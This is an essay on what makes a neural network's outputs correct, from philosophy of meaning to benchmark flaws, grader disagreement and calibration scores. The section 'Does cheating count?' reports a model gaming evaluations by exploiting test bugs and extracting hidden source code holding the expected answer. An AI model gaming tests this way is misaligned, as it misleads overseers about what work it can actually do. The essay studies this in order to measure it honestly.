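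Boghossian later gave up the argument from the correct use of words. In "The Normativity of Content" (2003), he argued from belief instead, holding that a person ought to believe something only if it is true, and that understanding what belief is requires recognizing this. Glüer and Wikforss object that this norm cannot guide anyone. To follow the instruction "believe that there is a cat only if there is a cat", a person must first decide whether there is a cat, and by then she already has the belief. Engineers face the same difficulty when they want a network to return "cat" only for cats, because they cannot train it to do so until someone has labelled some photographs. Still, the objection shows only that the norm is useless as an instruction. Other people can assess a belief or an output by a norm that did not help produce it.

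If Hattiangadi, Glüer and Wikforss are right, a naturalist theory of meaning has to find natural facts that separate correct uses of a word from incorrect ones, but it does not have to derive an "ought" from them. The first task is still hard, because the theory must count Smith, who forgets to carry, as wrong about 19 + 19. But naturalists can now use a theory of meaning to explain which outputs meet the standard, and the engineering reply to explain why someone with a given goal should care. This two-part position is the best that naturalists have, and I think most of the normativity objection does not apply to it.

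It leaves open where the standard comes from. At the fairground, somebody chose the standard of 120 centimetres. For a classifier, naturalists can point to what its users want and what they mean by "cat", but they still have to explain how those thoughts come to be about cats, just as they do for the designers' intentions in teleosemantics.

### Correction as a social practice

Another tradition looks for standards in how people correct one another and ask for reasons. It goes back to Wittgenstein's example of a private diary, which *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio 2026) uses to introduce the idea. Someone writes "S" in a diary whenever she has a certain sensation. One day she has a slightly different sensation and writes "S" again. Nobody else can check whether this was a mistake, and she has only her own impression to go by, so whatever seems right to her is right. Wittgenstein concluded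 that "right" has no use here. A sign has a correct use only where other people could in principle check it. The same problem arises when we judge a network only by its own outputs.

In Kripke's own answer to his sceptic, we say that someone means addition by "plus" when her answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct her when they don't. Boghossian objected that a community, like an individual, can be disposed to make mistakes. If everyone who saw a photograph of a raccoon from behind called it a cat, agreement would make "cat" the right label. The objection does not refute Kripke, because he was describing when people are entitled to say that someone means addition, not defining the right answer. It does rule out the simpler view that an output is correct if enough people accept it. Ecologists who recheck the labels of an image collection assume that a label can be wrong even if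 nobody has disagreed with it yet.

Robert Brandom gave the most detailed version of the social view in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He argued that norms cannot all be explicit rules, because people can apply a rule correctly or incorrectly, and a further rule for applying it would raise the same problem. They also cannot be regularities in behaviour, because any stretch of behaviour fits many regularities, as Kripke's sums fit both plus and quus. Brandom located norms in the way speakers treat one another. A speaker who asserts something undertakes a commitment, which others may challenge, and is entitled to it if they can give good reasons. Each participant keeps score of what the others are committed and entitled to. Anyone's scorekeeping can also be challenged, so the majority's view does not settle what is correct.

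Because "commitment" and "entitlement" are already normative words, Brandom's account does not reduce correctness to natural facts, and he did not offer it as a reduction. A naturalist could try to replace these words with facts about who rewards or punishes whom, but people sometimes punish correct answers, as when a teacher mistakenly marks the correct answer 125 wrong.

One advantage of Brandom's view is that it lets us identify faults other than falsehood. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) applies the view to language models whose claims are stronger than their grounds. Suppose a model summarises one small trial by writing that a drug works for all patients. Readers may take that as settled and reason from it. The summary was faulty when the model wrote it, even if later trials confirm it.

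### Do language models take part?

If correctness depends on a practice, it may matter whether language models belong to it. Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, starts from a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. An octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the islanders' messages, and begins to impersonate one of them. Then the other islander asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus will fail because it has never connected the word "stick" with sticks. Gubelmann replies that the octopus lacks conversation on the topic rather than contact with sticks, and that it could give good advice if it had also listened to two islanders who talked about nothing but fighting off bears.

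Gubelmann argues that anyone who still thinks something is missing is assuming that words get their meaning by being matched with things. He prefers the view that meaning consists in norm-governed use. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) also attributes to him the claim that such norms leave traces in training data, from which models can in principle learn them. This is plausible, but breaches of a norm leave traces too. The data contain both the myth about the Great Wall and corrections of it, and one must already know the norm to tell which is the breach.

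In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) interpret Gubelmann as claiming that training with human feedback brings models into some norm-governed practices. They reply that people use models within such practices, but the models do not take part in them. A reward during training changes the model's weights, but the model does not understand the reward as a reason and cannot consider whether to accept it. When a model produces the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", the person who relies on the sentence is responsible for it.

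The point about rewards is sound, but it concerns training. In conversation, a user can object that the model failed to carry a digit, and the model can concede the mistake or defend its answer. Floridi and colleagues would deny that this counts as giving reasons, because they think commitments presuppose conscious agency. Brandom explains commitments by how participants treat one another, and it is not obvious that this requires consciousness. Better performance by models would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what participating in the exchange of reasons involves.

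Floridi and colleagues also give a formal test of a model's answers. For a person in situation $h$, let $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ be the set of claims that she could take from the model's output, and $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ the set that an idealised person could draw from reliable human sources. The output is sound if

$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

and otherwise the model has hallucinated. The test makes human practice the standard, but it does not make practice the measure of truth. If the sources share an error, a model that repeats it is sound and wrong, and a claim that none of them supports may be true by luck. The test also depends on the word "reliable", which is itself a term of appraisal.

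Fenoglio draws a sharper line between people and models, holding that only people enforce correctness, only people are accountable, and an output has no standing until someone takes it up. An output can therefore be wrong without being the model's mistake, because the model never made a commitment. He holds that the difference is one of position, not ability, so no test of behaviour could show that a model had crossed the line. He leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position. Likewise, he treats conventions that emerge among interacting models as stable patterns that become norms only when people adopt them. That is persuasive for mere patterns, but it would be less so if the models also challenged and corrected one another, since human practices presumably began with something similar.

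Leighton takes a middle position in *Do LLMs Speak?*, arguing that models respond to norms but do not own them. Models adjust and repair what they have written when someone corrects them, but they do not treat their claims as commitments for which others can hold them to account. Leighton reports that Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye go much further and argue that the outputs of language models are literally meaningless. Even meaningless outputs would still be open to criticism. Leighton imagines that someone absent-mindedly scribbles a note reading "It's raining", without intending to tell anybody anything. A passer-by can still read the note and plan accordingly, and if the sky is clear, it has misled her.

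### What follows for a network

The views differ most over outputs that nobody uses. Suppose a wildlife project abandons its cameras, but one keeps running, and its classifier stores the label "cat" for a passing raccoon on a memory card that nobody reads. Hattiangadi, Glüer and Wikforss would call the label false, given what the project's members meant by "cat", but would deny that any "ought" follows. Quine's engineer can add only that it would be a bad label for anyone who wanted to count cats. Churchland would have trouble faulting it, because no prediction or action goes wrong. The label has no standing on Fenoglio's account. Boghossian's 1989 argument implies that there is already a normative fact about the label, but it is hard to say whom that fact binds.

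Once a biologist finds the card and starts counting cats, nearly everyone in the debate would reject the label, but they would disagree about what role a description of the network's workings plays. If "correct" only sorts outputs, the description doesn't affect the verdict, because the biologist needs to know only what the animal was and what "cat" means. For the engineer, the description is evidence about how to achieve a goal. If the network confuses the two animals when the tail is hidden, a biologist who wants an accurate count should add photographs of raccoons from behind to the training data.

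On Brandom's view, the description can also be a reason for or against relying on an output. Suppose the next label on the card is "cat" and the animal is a cat, but researchers find that the network returned "cat" because of the fence behind it. The label is still true, but the biologist who accepted it because the network returned it is no longer entitled to it and has to look at the photograph herself.

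## Who or what sets the standards used to mark outputs?

A biologist who doubts one label can look at the photograph, but developers who compare networks on thousands of outputs cannot examine each one. They usually rely on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a standard for marking them. People choose the tasks and record the right answers or write tests, and a program or another network marks the outputs. A mistake at any of these steps can change a network's score even though its weights stay the same.

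| Standard | How people make it | What could show that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Annotators look at an item and answer a question about it | The item, or the rule they had to apply to it |
| Reference answer | An expert solves a problem and records the result | The problem itself, worked through again |
| Test | Programmers write code that runs the output and checks what it does | The description of the task |
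| Grader | Developers instruct or train a language model to compare outputs with reference answers | The reference answer, and whatever makes that answer right |
| Written specification | A company writes down principles for its model's behaviour | The company's aims, and perhaps ethics |

### Labels for facts and labels for rules

Many labels record whether something breaks a rule, such as a website's policy on comments. A cheap way to get such labels is to ask annotators which features an item has and let a program apply the rule to their answers. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this gives the same labels as asking annotators directly whether the item breaks the rule.

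The researchers invented a dress code, a policy for school meals, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each rule, they gathered 2,000 images or short texts and had 20 people judge every item under each of two conditions. In the descriptive condition, participants did not see the rule and only marked which of the three features were present. The researchers counted a violation if a participant marked at least one. In the normative condition, participants read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their decision.

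An item broke a rule exactly when it had one of the features, so the two methods should have agreed on average. But the share of participants whose answers amounted to "violation" differed by about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and about 20 for meals and dogs, and was usually higher in the descriptive condition. Suppose 12 out of 20 people say that a dog in a photograph is large, but only 9 out of another 20 say that it breaks a rule against large dogs. A majority vote would label the photograph a violation under the first method but not the second. The two conditions gave significantly different results for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, rising to 63% among the meals that had divided the descriptive annotators most.

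Lack of context does not explain the gap. When the researchers told descriptive participants how their answers would be used, such as to decide whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting", the two conditions still differed. Balagopalan and colleagues hypothesize that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge violations because a wrong accusation is more likely to harm someone than a wrong description. All their participants came from one online platform.

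The researchers then trained networks on each set of labels and measured accuracy by agreement with the normative labels, which put the networks trained on descriptive labels at a disadvantage from the start. Those networks were less accurate and reported more violations where the normative labels showed none. The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from making 20% to 40% of the training labels noisy, or from discarding at least half of the training data. Balagopalan and colleagues justify using the normative labels as the standard on the grounds that such systems are meant to reproduce people's judgements about rules. They call these labels only "arguably" correct, and they leave open whether people ought to settle the facts first and then apply the rule. A complete description of two of these networks would explain why one reports more violations than the other, but not whether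 it reports *too many*, which depends on which group of annotators is right.

### Tests for code

Computer programs look easier to mark because anyone can run them. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task includes a reported problem and the code from before a programmer fixed it. The model must change the code so that it passes two sets of tests, which the model does not see. One set fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed. The other checks that everything else still works.

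In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated that 5% to 10% of those 500 were still flawed. The true share is higher. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six software engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138, or 59.4%. This percentage can't be applied to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed. But even if those 362 are all sound, the 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark.

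Some tests were too narrow. In one task, users of a tool that draws diagrams of Python code wanted it to read type hints, which are notes about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't mention that name, so a model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before the tests check anything else. Other tests were too broad. One came from a programmer who had fixed three faults at once in a function for modular arithmetic, but the description given to the model covered only one. Models often fixed that fault correctly and failed because they had left the other two.

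OpenAI's reviewers judged the tests by the task description, and counted a test as faulty if it rejected programs that did what the description asked. The same test may have met the standard of the people who wrote it, who wanted to check their own change, including a function they had named `get_annotation`. It became a bad test when someone else used it to mark different solutions.

A model can also pass a faulty test for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a recollection that a later version of the software had this parameter. The solution passed the tests, but that is poor evidence that the model could solve a problem that was not in its training data.

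OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation about five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, reports two separate reviews of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks in one, and engineers found 249 in the other. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. The estimates may differ partly because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests check too little and let incomplete solutions pass.

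Frontier models had raised their pass rate on this benchmark from 23.3% to 80.3%, or 587 tasks, in eight months. By the lower of OpenAI's two counts, 531 tasks were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Lenient tests, lucky guesses and memory could each have helped. Correcting the benchmark could therefore lower a model's score as well as raise it.

Even a fair test may miss what programmers care about. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review AI-written code. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. But the maintainers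 also accepted only 68% of the human-written reference solutions, although each had resolved the original problem. METR therefore treats 68% as a full score, so a model whose solutions they accept 34% of the time gets 50%. The adjustment is sensible for comparing models with people, but it also shows that maintainers' acceptance is an imperfect standard for judging the tests.

### Answers to mathematical problems

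Benchmarks can contain errors even in mathematics, where answer keys should be most reliable because nobody has to guess what the author wanted. FrontierMath consists of very hard unpublished problems written by mathematicians, with funding from OpenAI. A model submits a short program that returns its answer and gets one point if the answer is correct. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, but when Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had a random sample reviewed again, about one problem in 20 needed correction.

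In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, it released a new version on 12 June. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Those 147 problems are 42% of the 350, about eight times the earlier estimate.

A small case from another benchmark makes it easier to see what the reviewers were checking against. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, cleaned up Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems. One of them asks for all pairs of positive integers $(m, n)$ for which $mn - 1$ divides $m^2 + n^2$. The answer key lists $(2,1)$, $(3,1)$, $(1,2)$ and $(1,3)$. But the pair $(9, 2)$ also works:

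$$9 \cdot 2 - 1 = 17, \qquad 9^2 + 2^2 = 85 = 5 \cdot 17$$

GPT-5 answered that the solutions are all the pairs with $m^2 + n^2 = 5(mn - 1)$. This is correct. There are infinitely many such pairs, because any solution $(m, n)$ with $m < n$ leads to a larger one, $(5n - m, n)$. For example, $(1,2)$ leads to $(9,2)$, and $(2,9)$ leads to $(43,9)$.

A second language model, GPT-5 mini, followed its instructions to treat the key as correct and marked this answer wrong. Omni-Judge, an older grader built for the benchmark, marked it right, but was usually the less reliable of the two. Ballon and colleagues had two mathematicians examine 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the graders disagreed. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the cases where neither the problem nor the key was faulty, mostly because it failed to recognise that two expressions were equal. This is not its overall error rate, since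 the sample contains only disputed answers. The choice of grader also changed which of five models came first.

Developers could let a grader overrule the key, and it could then have marked GPT-5's answer here correct. But the grader would have to be better at mathematics than whoever wrote the key, or it would add mistakes of its own. Marking strictly by the key can also fail when a problem is incomplete. One problem in the original set asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown", but the figure is missing. GPT-5 pointed this out and asked for the figure. Omni-Judge marked the reply wrong because the answer in the key is 23, although nobody could have worked that out from the question.

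### Does cheating count?

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods that the task rules out, to get a better result. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

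| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of these estimates as a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the highest estimate is far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure, since the longest of them take a person about a day. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so it is not a neutral choice. The first estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that was already several months old.

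The estimates differ so much because they measure different things. Counting cheating as failure shows how often the model finished tasks by permitted means, but not how often it could have done so, because a model that copied an answer might also have been able to work it out. The estimate that counts cheating as success measures how well the model obtains passing marks by any method. METR's standard rule is better for someone who wants to know what work the model will do as instructed. But METR notes that the wording of the tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat, so some of these failures may come from the instructions.

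This standard takes into account how the model reached its output. Two identical answers can deserve different marks if one model solved the task and the other copied the solution. Unlike in the case of the raccoon labelled "cat", a record of the model's steps can therefore determine whether an answer passes, but only because METR has ruled out certain steps. In a competition to find security holes, for example, extracting the hidden code might win.

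### Written specifications

Many language model outputs have no answer key. For these, companies write specifications that describe how a model should behave, and use them in training. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests on which such specifications conflict or give too little guidance.

The researchers started with 3,307 values that models had expressed in real conversations, drew random pairs, and had language models write requests that would force a choice between the two values. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its computing costs. The researchers collected replies from 12 models to more than 300,000 requests and scored each reply from 0 to 6 by how strongly it favoured each value. In more than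 220,000 cases at least two models differed significantly, and in more than 70,000 most of the models diverged.

These numbers do not count faults in any specification, because the requests were difficult by design and the 12 models came from four companies, which may want different behaviour. A comparison of five OpenAI models is better evidence, since OpenAI had trained all five to follow its published specification. Three models, including o3, which was also one of the five, judged whether the replies complied with it. A majority of the judges faulted all five replies on 0.7% of the requests where the OpenAI models hardly differed, and on 9.7% of those where they differed most. Zhang and colleagues reason that if five very different replies all break the rules, there may be no reply that satisfies them. In one case, supplying information broke a safety principle and refusing broke the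 instruction to "assume best intentions".

The judges often disagreed with one another. They assessed 5,000 replies, and Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5% and o3 with 35.5%. Any two of them gave the same verdict between 67.5% and 76.8% of the time, or 72.3% on average. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If two judges each found fault at random with 40% of the replies, they would agree $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 52\%$ of the time. A measure called Fleiss' kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement beyond chance with the most there could have been:

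$$\kappa = \frac{0.723 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.42$$

Kappa is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce, so 0.42 is moderate.

Some of the disputes were about how to interpret a principle. A parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change that would still prepare children for college, and the model wrote one. o3 approved the reply because it contained no false statements. Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out two well-established theories was itself inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and concluded that most came from different interpretations, not oversight. If they are right, a better judge would not settle the question. The specification leaves open whether a misleading omission counts as an inaccuracy, so OpenAI would have to decide.

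### Conventions, or attempts to get something right?

One could conclude that all these standards are conventions. Someone at METR decided that cheating counts as failure, and someone could decide otherwise. The reviewers who faulted the coding tests relied on task descriptions, which other people had written. Social-practice theories of correctness make this view more attractive because they require no standard beyond the ways people correct one another.

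This view is hard to reconcile with the history of FrontierMath. If expert reviewers' approval made an answer correct, the later review could have changed the key but could not have *discovered* errors in it. Yet Epoch AI took itself to be discovering errors, and the pair $(9, 2)$ satisfied the condition in the Omni-MATH problem long before anyone noticed that it was missing from the reference answer. Someone who holds that standards are conventions can reply that mathematicians have merely applied a deeper convention, their rules of proof. But even under those rules, agreement among mathematicians does not make a result right. Reviewers who check one another's proofs treat agreement as evidence, which can mislead.

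If OpenAI never considered whether an omission can be inaccurate, its specification may have no right reading on that point until the company chooses one. Critics can still argue that the choice is bad, for example because it misleads children, but their argument is then about ethics and not about what the document means.

People choose some parts of most marking standards but not others. They choose which problems to set and whether a model may use outside help, but not which pairs of numbers solve a problem. In the dog experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues, nothing in a photograph determines how big a dog must be to count as "large", so when annotators disagree about a medium-sized dog, perhaps none of them is wrong. But suppose the building's owners ban dogs over 20 kilograms. They could have picked another number, as with the height limit at the fairground, but once they have picked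 this one, twenty annotators guessing from a photograph can all be wrong about whether a dog is allowed.

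## What does calibration measure, and how well calibrated are current models?

An answer key sorts outputs into right and wrong. Many networks also attach a probability to each output, and no single outcome can show that such a probability was wrong. As the philosopher Bas van Fraassen points out in *Calibration* (1983), a weather forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. Similarly, if a network labels a raccoon "cat" with a confidence of 0.90, the label is wrong, but the confidence may have been reasonable. We can judge a network's probabilities only by looking at many outputs together.

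A network is well calibrated if, among the outputs to which it gives confidence $p$, a share $p$ is correct:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

### Two scores for confidence

The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort $n$ outputs into groups, or bins, by confidence, for example from 0 to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. If bin $b$ contains $n_b$ outputs with average confidence $\bar p_b$, and a share $\bar y_b$ of them is correct, the error is

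$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|\bar p_b - \bar y_b|$$

The Brier score, which dates from 1950 and comes from weather forecasting, needs no bins. If output $i$ has confidence $p_i$, and $y_i$ is 1 when the output is correct and 0 when it is not, the score is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose a network answers 100 questions. It gives 50 of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and 40 of those are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.6, and 30 of those are right. The first group is off by 0.1 and the second is exactly calibrated, so the calibration error is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.05$. The Brier score is

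$$\frac{40 \times 0.1^2 + 10 \times 0.9^2 + 30 \times 0.4^2 + 20 \times 0.6^2}{100} = 0.205$$

Now suppose someone keeps the answers but replaces every confidence with 0.7. Since 70 of the 100 answers are right, the calibration error falls to zero. But the Brier score gets slightly worse:

$$\frac{70 \times 0.3^2 + 30 \times 0.7^2}{100} = 0.21$$

The Brier score gets worse because it also rewards confidences that separate good answers from bad ones. The network's score of 0.205 has three parts. The first, $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, is the score for always stating the overall accuracy. From this we subtract 0.01, the average squared difference between each group's accuracy (0.8 and 0.6) and the overall accuracy (0.7). Then we add 0.005, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The network therefore gains more by telling the two groups apart than it loses by being overconfident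 about one of them.

The Brier score is also what statisticians call a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she really believes. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct and she states $c$, her expected score is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$$

Her stated confidence doesn't affect the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when $c = p$. Some other penalties that look just as sensible don't have this property. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 would have an expected penalty of $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$, while stating 1 would have an expected penalty of only 0.3, so she would score better by exaggerating her confidence.

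### Correcting the key

Suppose an audit of the answer key in the example finds that five of the ten answers marked wrong at confidence 0.9 were correct. Then 45 of those 50 answers are correct, and the network's calibration error falls to zero. The constant confidence of 0.7 is no longer perfectly calibrated, because 75 of the 100 answers are now correct.

| Confidences | ECE, old key | Brier, old key | ECE, corrected key | Brier, corrected key |
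|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own (0.9 and 0.6) | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0 | 0.165 |
| Always 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The audit changed nothing in the network. Calibration is a relation between a network's confidences and a standard of correctness, so we can't determine it from a description of the network alone, however complete. A good calibration score also doesn't show that the answer key is right. If the auditors were mistaken and the five answers really were wrong, the network would still look perfectly calibrated.

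Good models commonly have a calibration error of 0.05, and several benchmarks have turned out to contain more than 5% faulty items. Small differences in calibration between models may therefore reflect errors in the answer key.

### Choosing the groups

Measured calibration also depends on how we group the outputs into bins. Suppose a model gets 40 of 50 answers right at 0.9 confidence and 35 of 50 right at 0.6. With one bin for each confidence level, each bin is off by 0.1, so the calibration error is 0.1. If we put all 100 answers in one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.75, so the error is zero. Researchers therefore have to report their bins, and they don't all use the same ones.

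Calibration on a particular kind of input can matter more than calibration overall. Suppose the 50 answers at confidence 0.9 are labels for camera-trap photographs, and 45 of them are right. If all 25 labels for daytime photographs are right but only 20 of the 25 for night photographs are, the network is calibrated overall but underconfident on daytime photographs and overconfident on night ones. A biologist who studies nocturnal animals should rely on the 80% accuracy for night photographs, not the overall 90%.

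A network is multicalibrated for a list of groups if it is approximately calibrated within every group on the list. No imperfect network can be calibrated within every possible group, because its wrong answers form a group, and the only calibrated confidence for that group is zero. People therefore have to choose which groups matter, as they choose other standards.

Pooling different kinds of questions can even hide a contradiction, as in an example from van Fraassen. A forecaster answers three questions each morning for 100 days, and the last column shows how often the correct answer was yes.

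| Question | Stated probability | Share of days |
|---|---|---|
| Will it rain? | 0.3 | 0 |
| Will it rain or snow? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Will it rain, snow or hail? | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Of the 200 forecasts at 0.3, 60 came true, which is 30%. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated over the 300 forecasts. Yet she gave "rain, snow or hail" a lower probability than "rain or snow", which can't be right, because every day with rain or snow is also a day with rain, snow or hail.

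### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can be well calibrated and know very little. Someone who learns from an almanac that it rains on one day in five, and forecasts a 20% chance of rain every morning, will be well calibrated in a normal year without using any information about that day's weather. Similarly, assigning the constant confidence of 0.7 in the example requires knowing only the network's overall accuracy.

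Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, usually by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Constant confidences score 0.5, the same as chance. The network's own confidences in the example score about 0.62 under the old key.

Even good discrimination doesn't show that a network has good grounds for its answers. A classifier that returns "cat" because of a fence in the image could be well calibrated, and could separate right from wrong labels, as long as cats kept visiting that fence. Its confidences would stop matching its accuracy when the biologists moved the camera.

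### Is calibration a norm of belief?

Philosophers and statisticians have debated whether people ought to be calibrated, and why. Van Fraassen compares a judgement of probability to the decision to spend an evening at the theatre. Whether the decision was reasonable depends on what one knew beforehand, such as the reviews, but whether it was *vindicated* depends on how good the play turned out to be. He thinks calibration vindicates judgements of probability, and plays the same role for them that truth plays for ordinary theories.

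Van Fraassen uses calibration to explain why degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. In his view, a judgement is unreasonable if it rules out its own vindication in advance. Suppose someone gives rain or snow a probability of 1/5, but gives snow alone a probability of 1/3. If she made the same two forecasts every day, she could not be calibrated on both, because it can't snow on more days than it rains or snows. Van Fraassen argues that calibration is possible exactly when a person's judgements obey the laws of probability. The philosopher Michael Caie is among the critics of this argument. Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, explains that the argument starts from the idea that calibration is a "good-making feature" of a person's degrees of belief.

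In "The Well-Calibrated Bayesian" (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a forecaster must be certain she will be well calibrated in the long run if her probabilities are consistent with one another and she learns each outcome before making the next forecast. If her forecasts stay poorly calibrated, something is happening that she considered practically impossible, which is a strong reason to rethink her assumptions. Calibration should therefore matter to Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, as well as to frequentists, who define probability by how often things happen. When the statistician Larry Wasserman called the election forecaster Nate Silver a frequentist for emphasising calibration, *Yes, checking calibration of probability forecasts is part of Bayesian statistics* (2012) replied that Bayesians check it too.

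Teddy Seidenfeld objected in 1985 that Dawid's theorem can't help us choose between forecasters, because two people with consistent but very different opinions will each be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. In the short run, he argued, scoring people by calibration gives them an incentive to misstate their beliefs. Suppose a quiz player has the same record as the network in the example, with 40 right out of 50 at confidence 0.9 and 30 out of 50 at 0.6. She then gets 50 more questions whose answers she knows for certain. If she honestly states 1.0, her calibration error is 0.033. If she states 0.9 instead, 90 of her 100 answers at 0.9 are right, and her calibration error is zero. But her Brier score gets worse, from 0.137 to 0.140, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule and calibration error is not.

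James Joyce, in "A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism" (1998), argued that degrees of belief should be close to the truth, and that calibration is a poor measure of closeness. Someone who gives every true statement on a list a probability of 0.9 and every false one 0.1 is underconfident, with a calibration error of 0.1, but her Brier score is 0.01 (lower is better). If 70% of the statements are true, someone who gives them all 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.21. The first person's opinions still seem better, because they distinguish the true statements from the false ones.

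The argument for obeying the laws of probability can also be based on accuracy instead of calibration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* describes arguments that a set of beliefs is flawed if another set would be more accurate however the world turned out. For example, if someone gives both "rain" and "no rain" a probability of 0.6, their squared errors add up to 0.52 whether or not it rains. Giving each a probability of 0.5 would lower the total to 0.50 in either case.

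Seidenfeld and Joyce are right that calibration is a bad goal to pursue on its own, but their objections don't rule out using it as a test for faulty confidences. If a network gives 0.9 to a large number of answers and only 60% of them are right, something is wrong with its confidences, whatever its other merits. Failing this test by a wide margin is strong evidence against a network, although passing it is only weak evidence in the network's favour.

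### How the measurements began

Guo and colleagues started much of the current work with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They found that the deep image classifiers of the time were more accurate than older, smaller networks but much more overconfident. They also found a simple remedy, which is to divide all of a classifier's scores by one number before converting them into probabilities. This makes the confidences less extreme without changing any label, but choosing the number requires examples with known answers.

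*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large language models could be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The paper predates the models in use today. Researchers now often ask a model to state its confidence in words or numbers, partly because companies frequently don't release the probabilities the model computes.

### Guessing when people will die

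Models may be overconfident on one test and underconfident on another simply because the tests differ in difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called LifeEval to study difficulty separately. The model is given a person's sex and current age and guesses their age at death. It then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the real probabilities from US Social Security Administration life tables.

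This answer key gives the probability that an answer is right, while most can only show whether it was right. It can do this because each question specifies a reference class, such as men who have reached 80. If the question also included the fact that the man smoked, the correct probability would be different.

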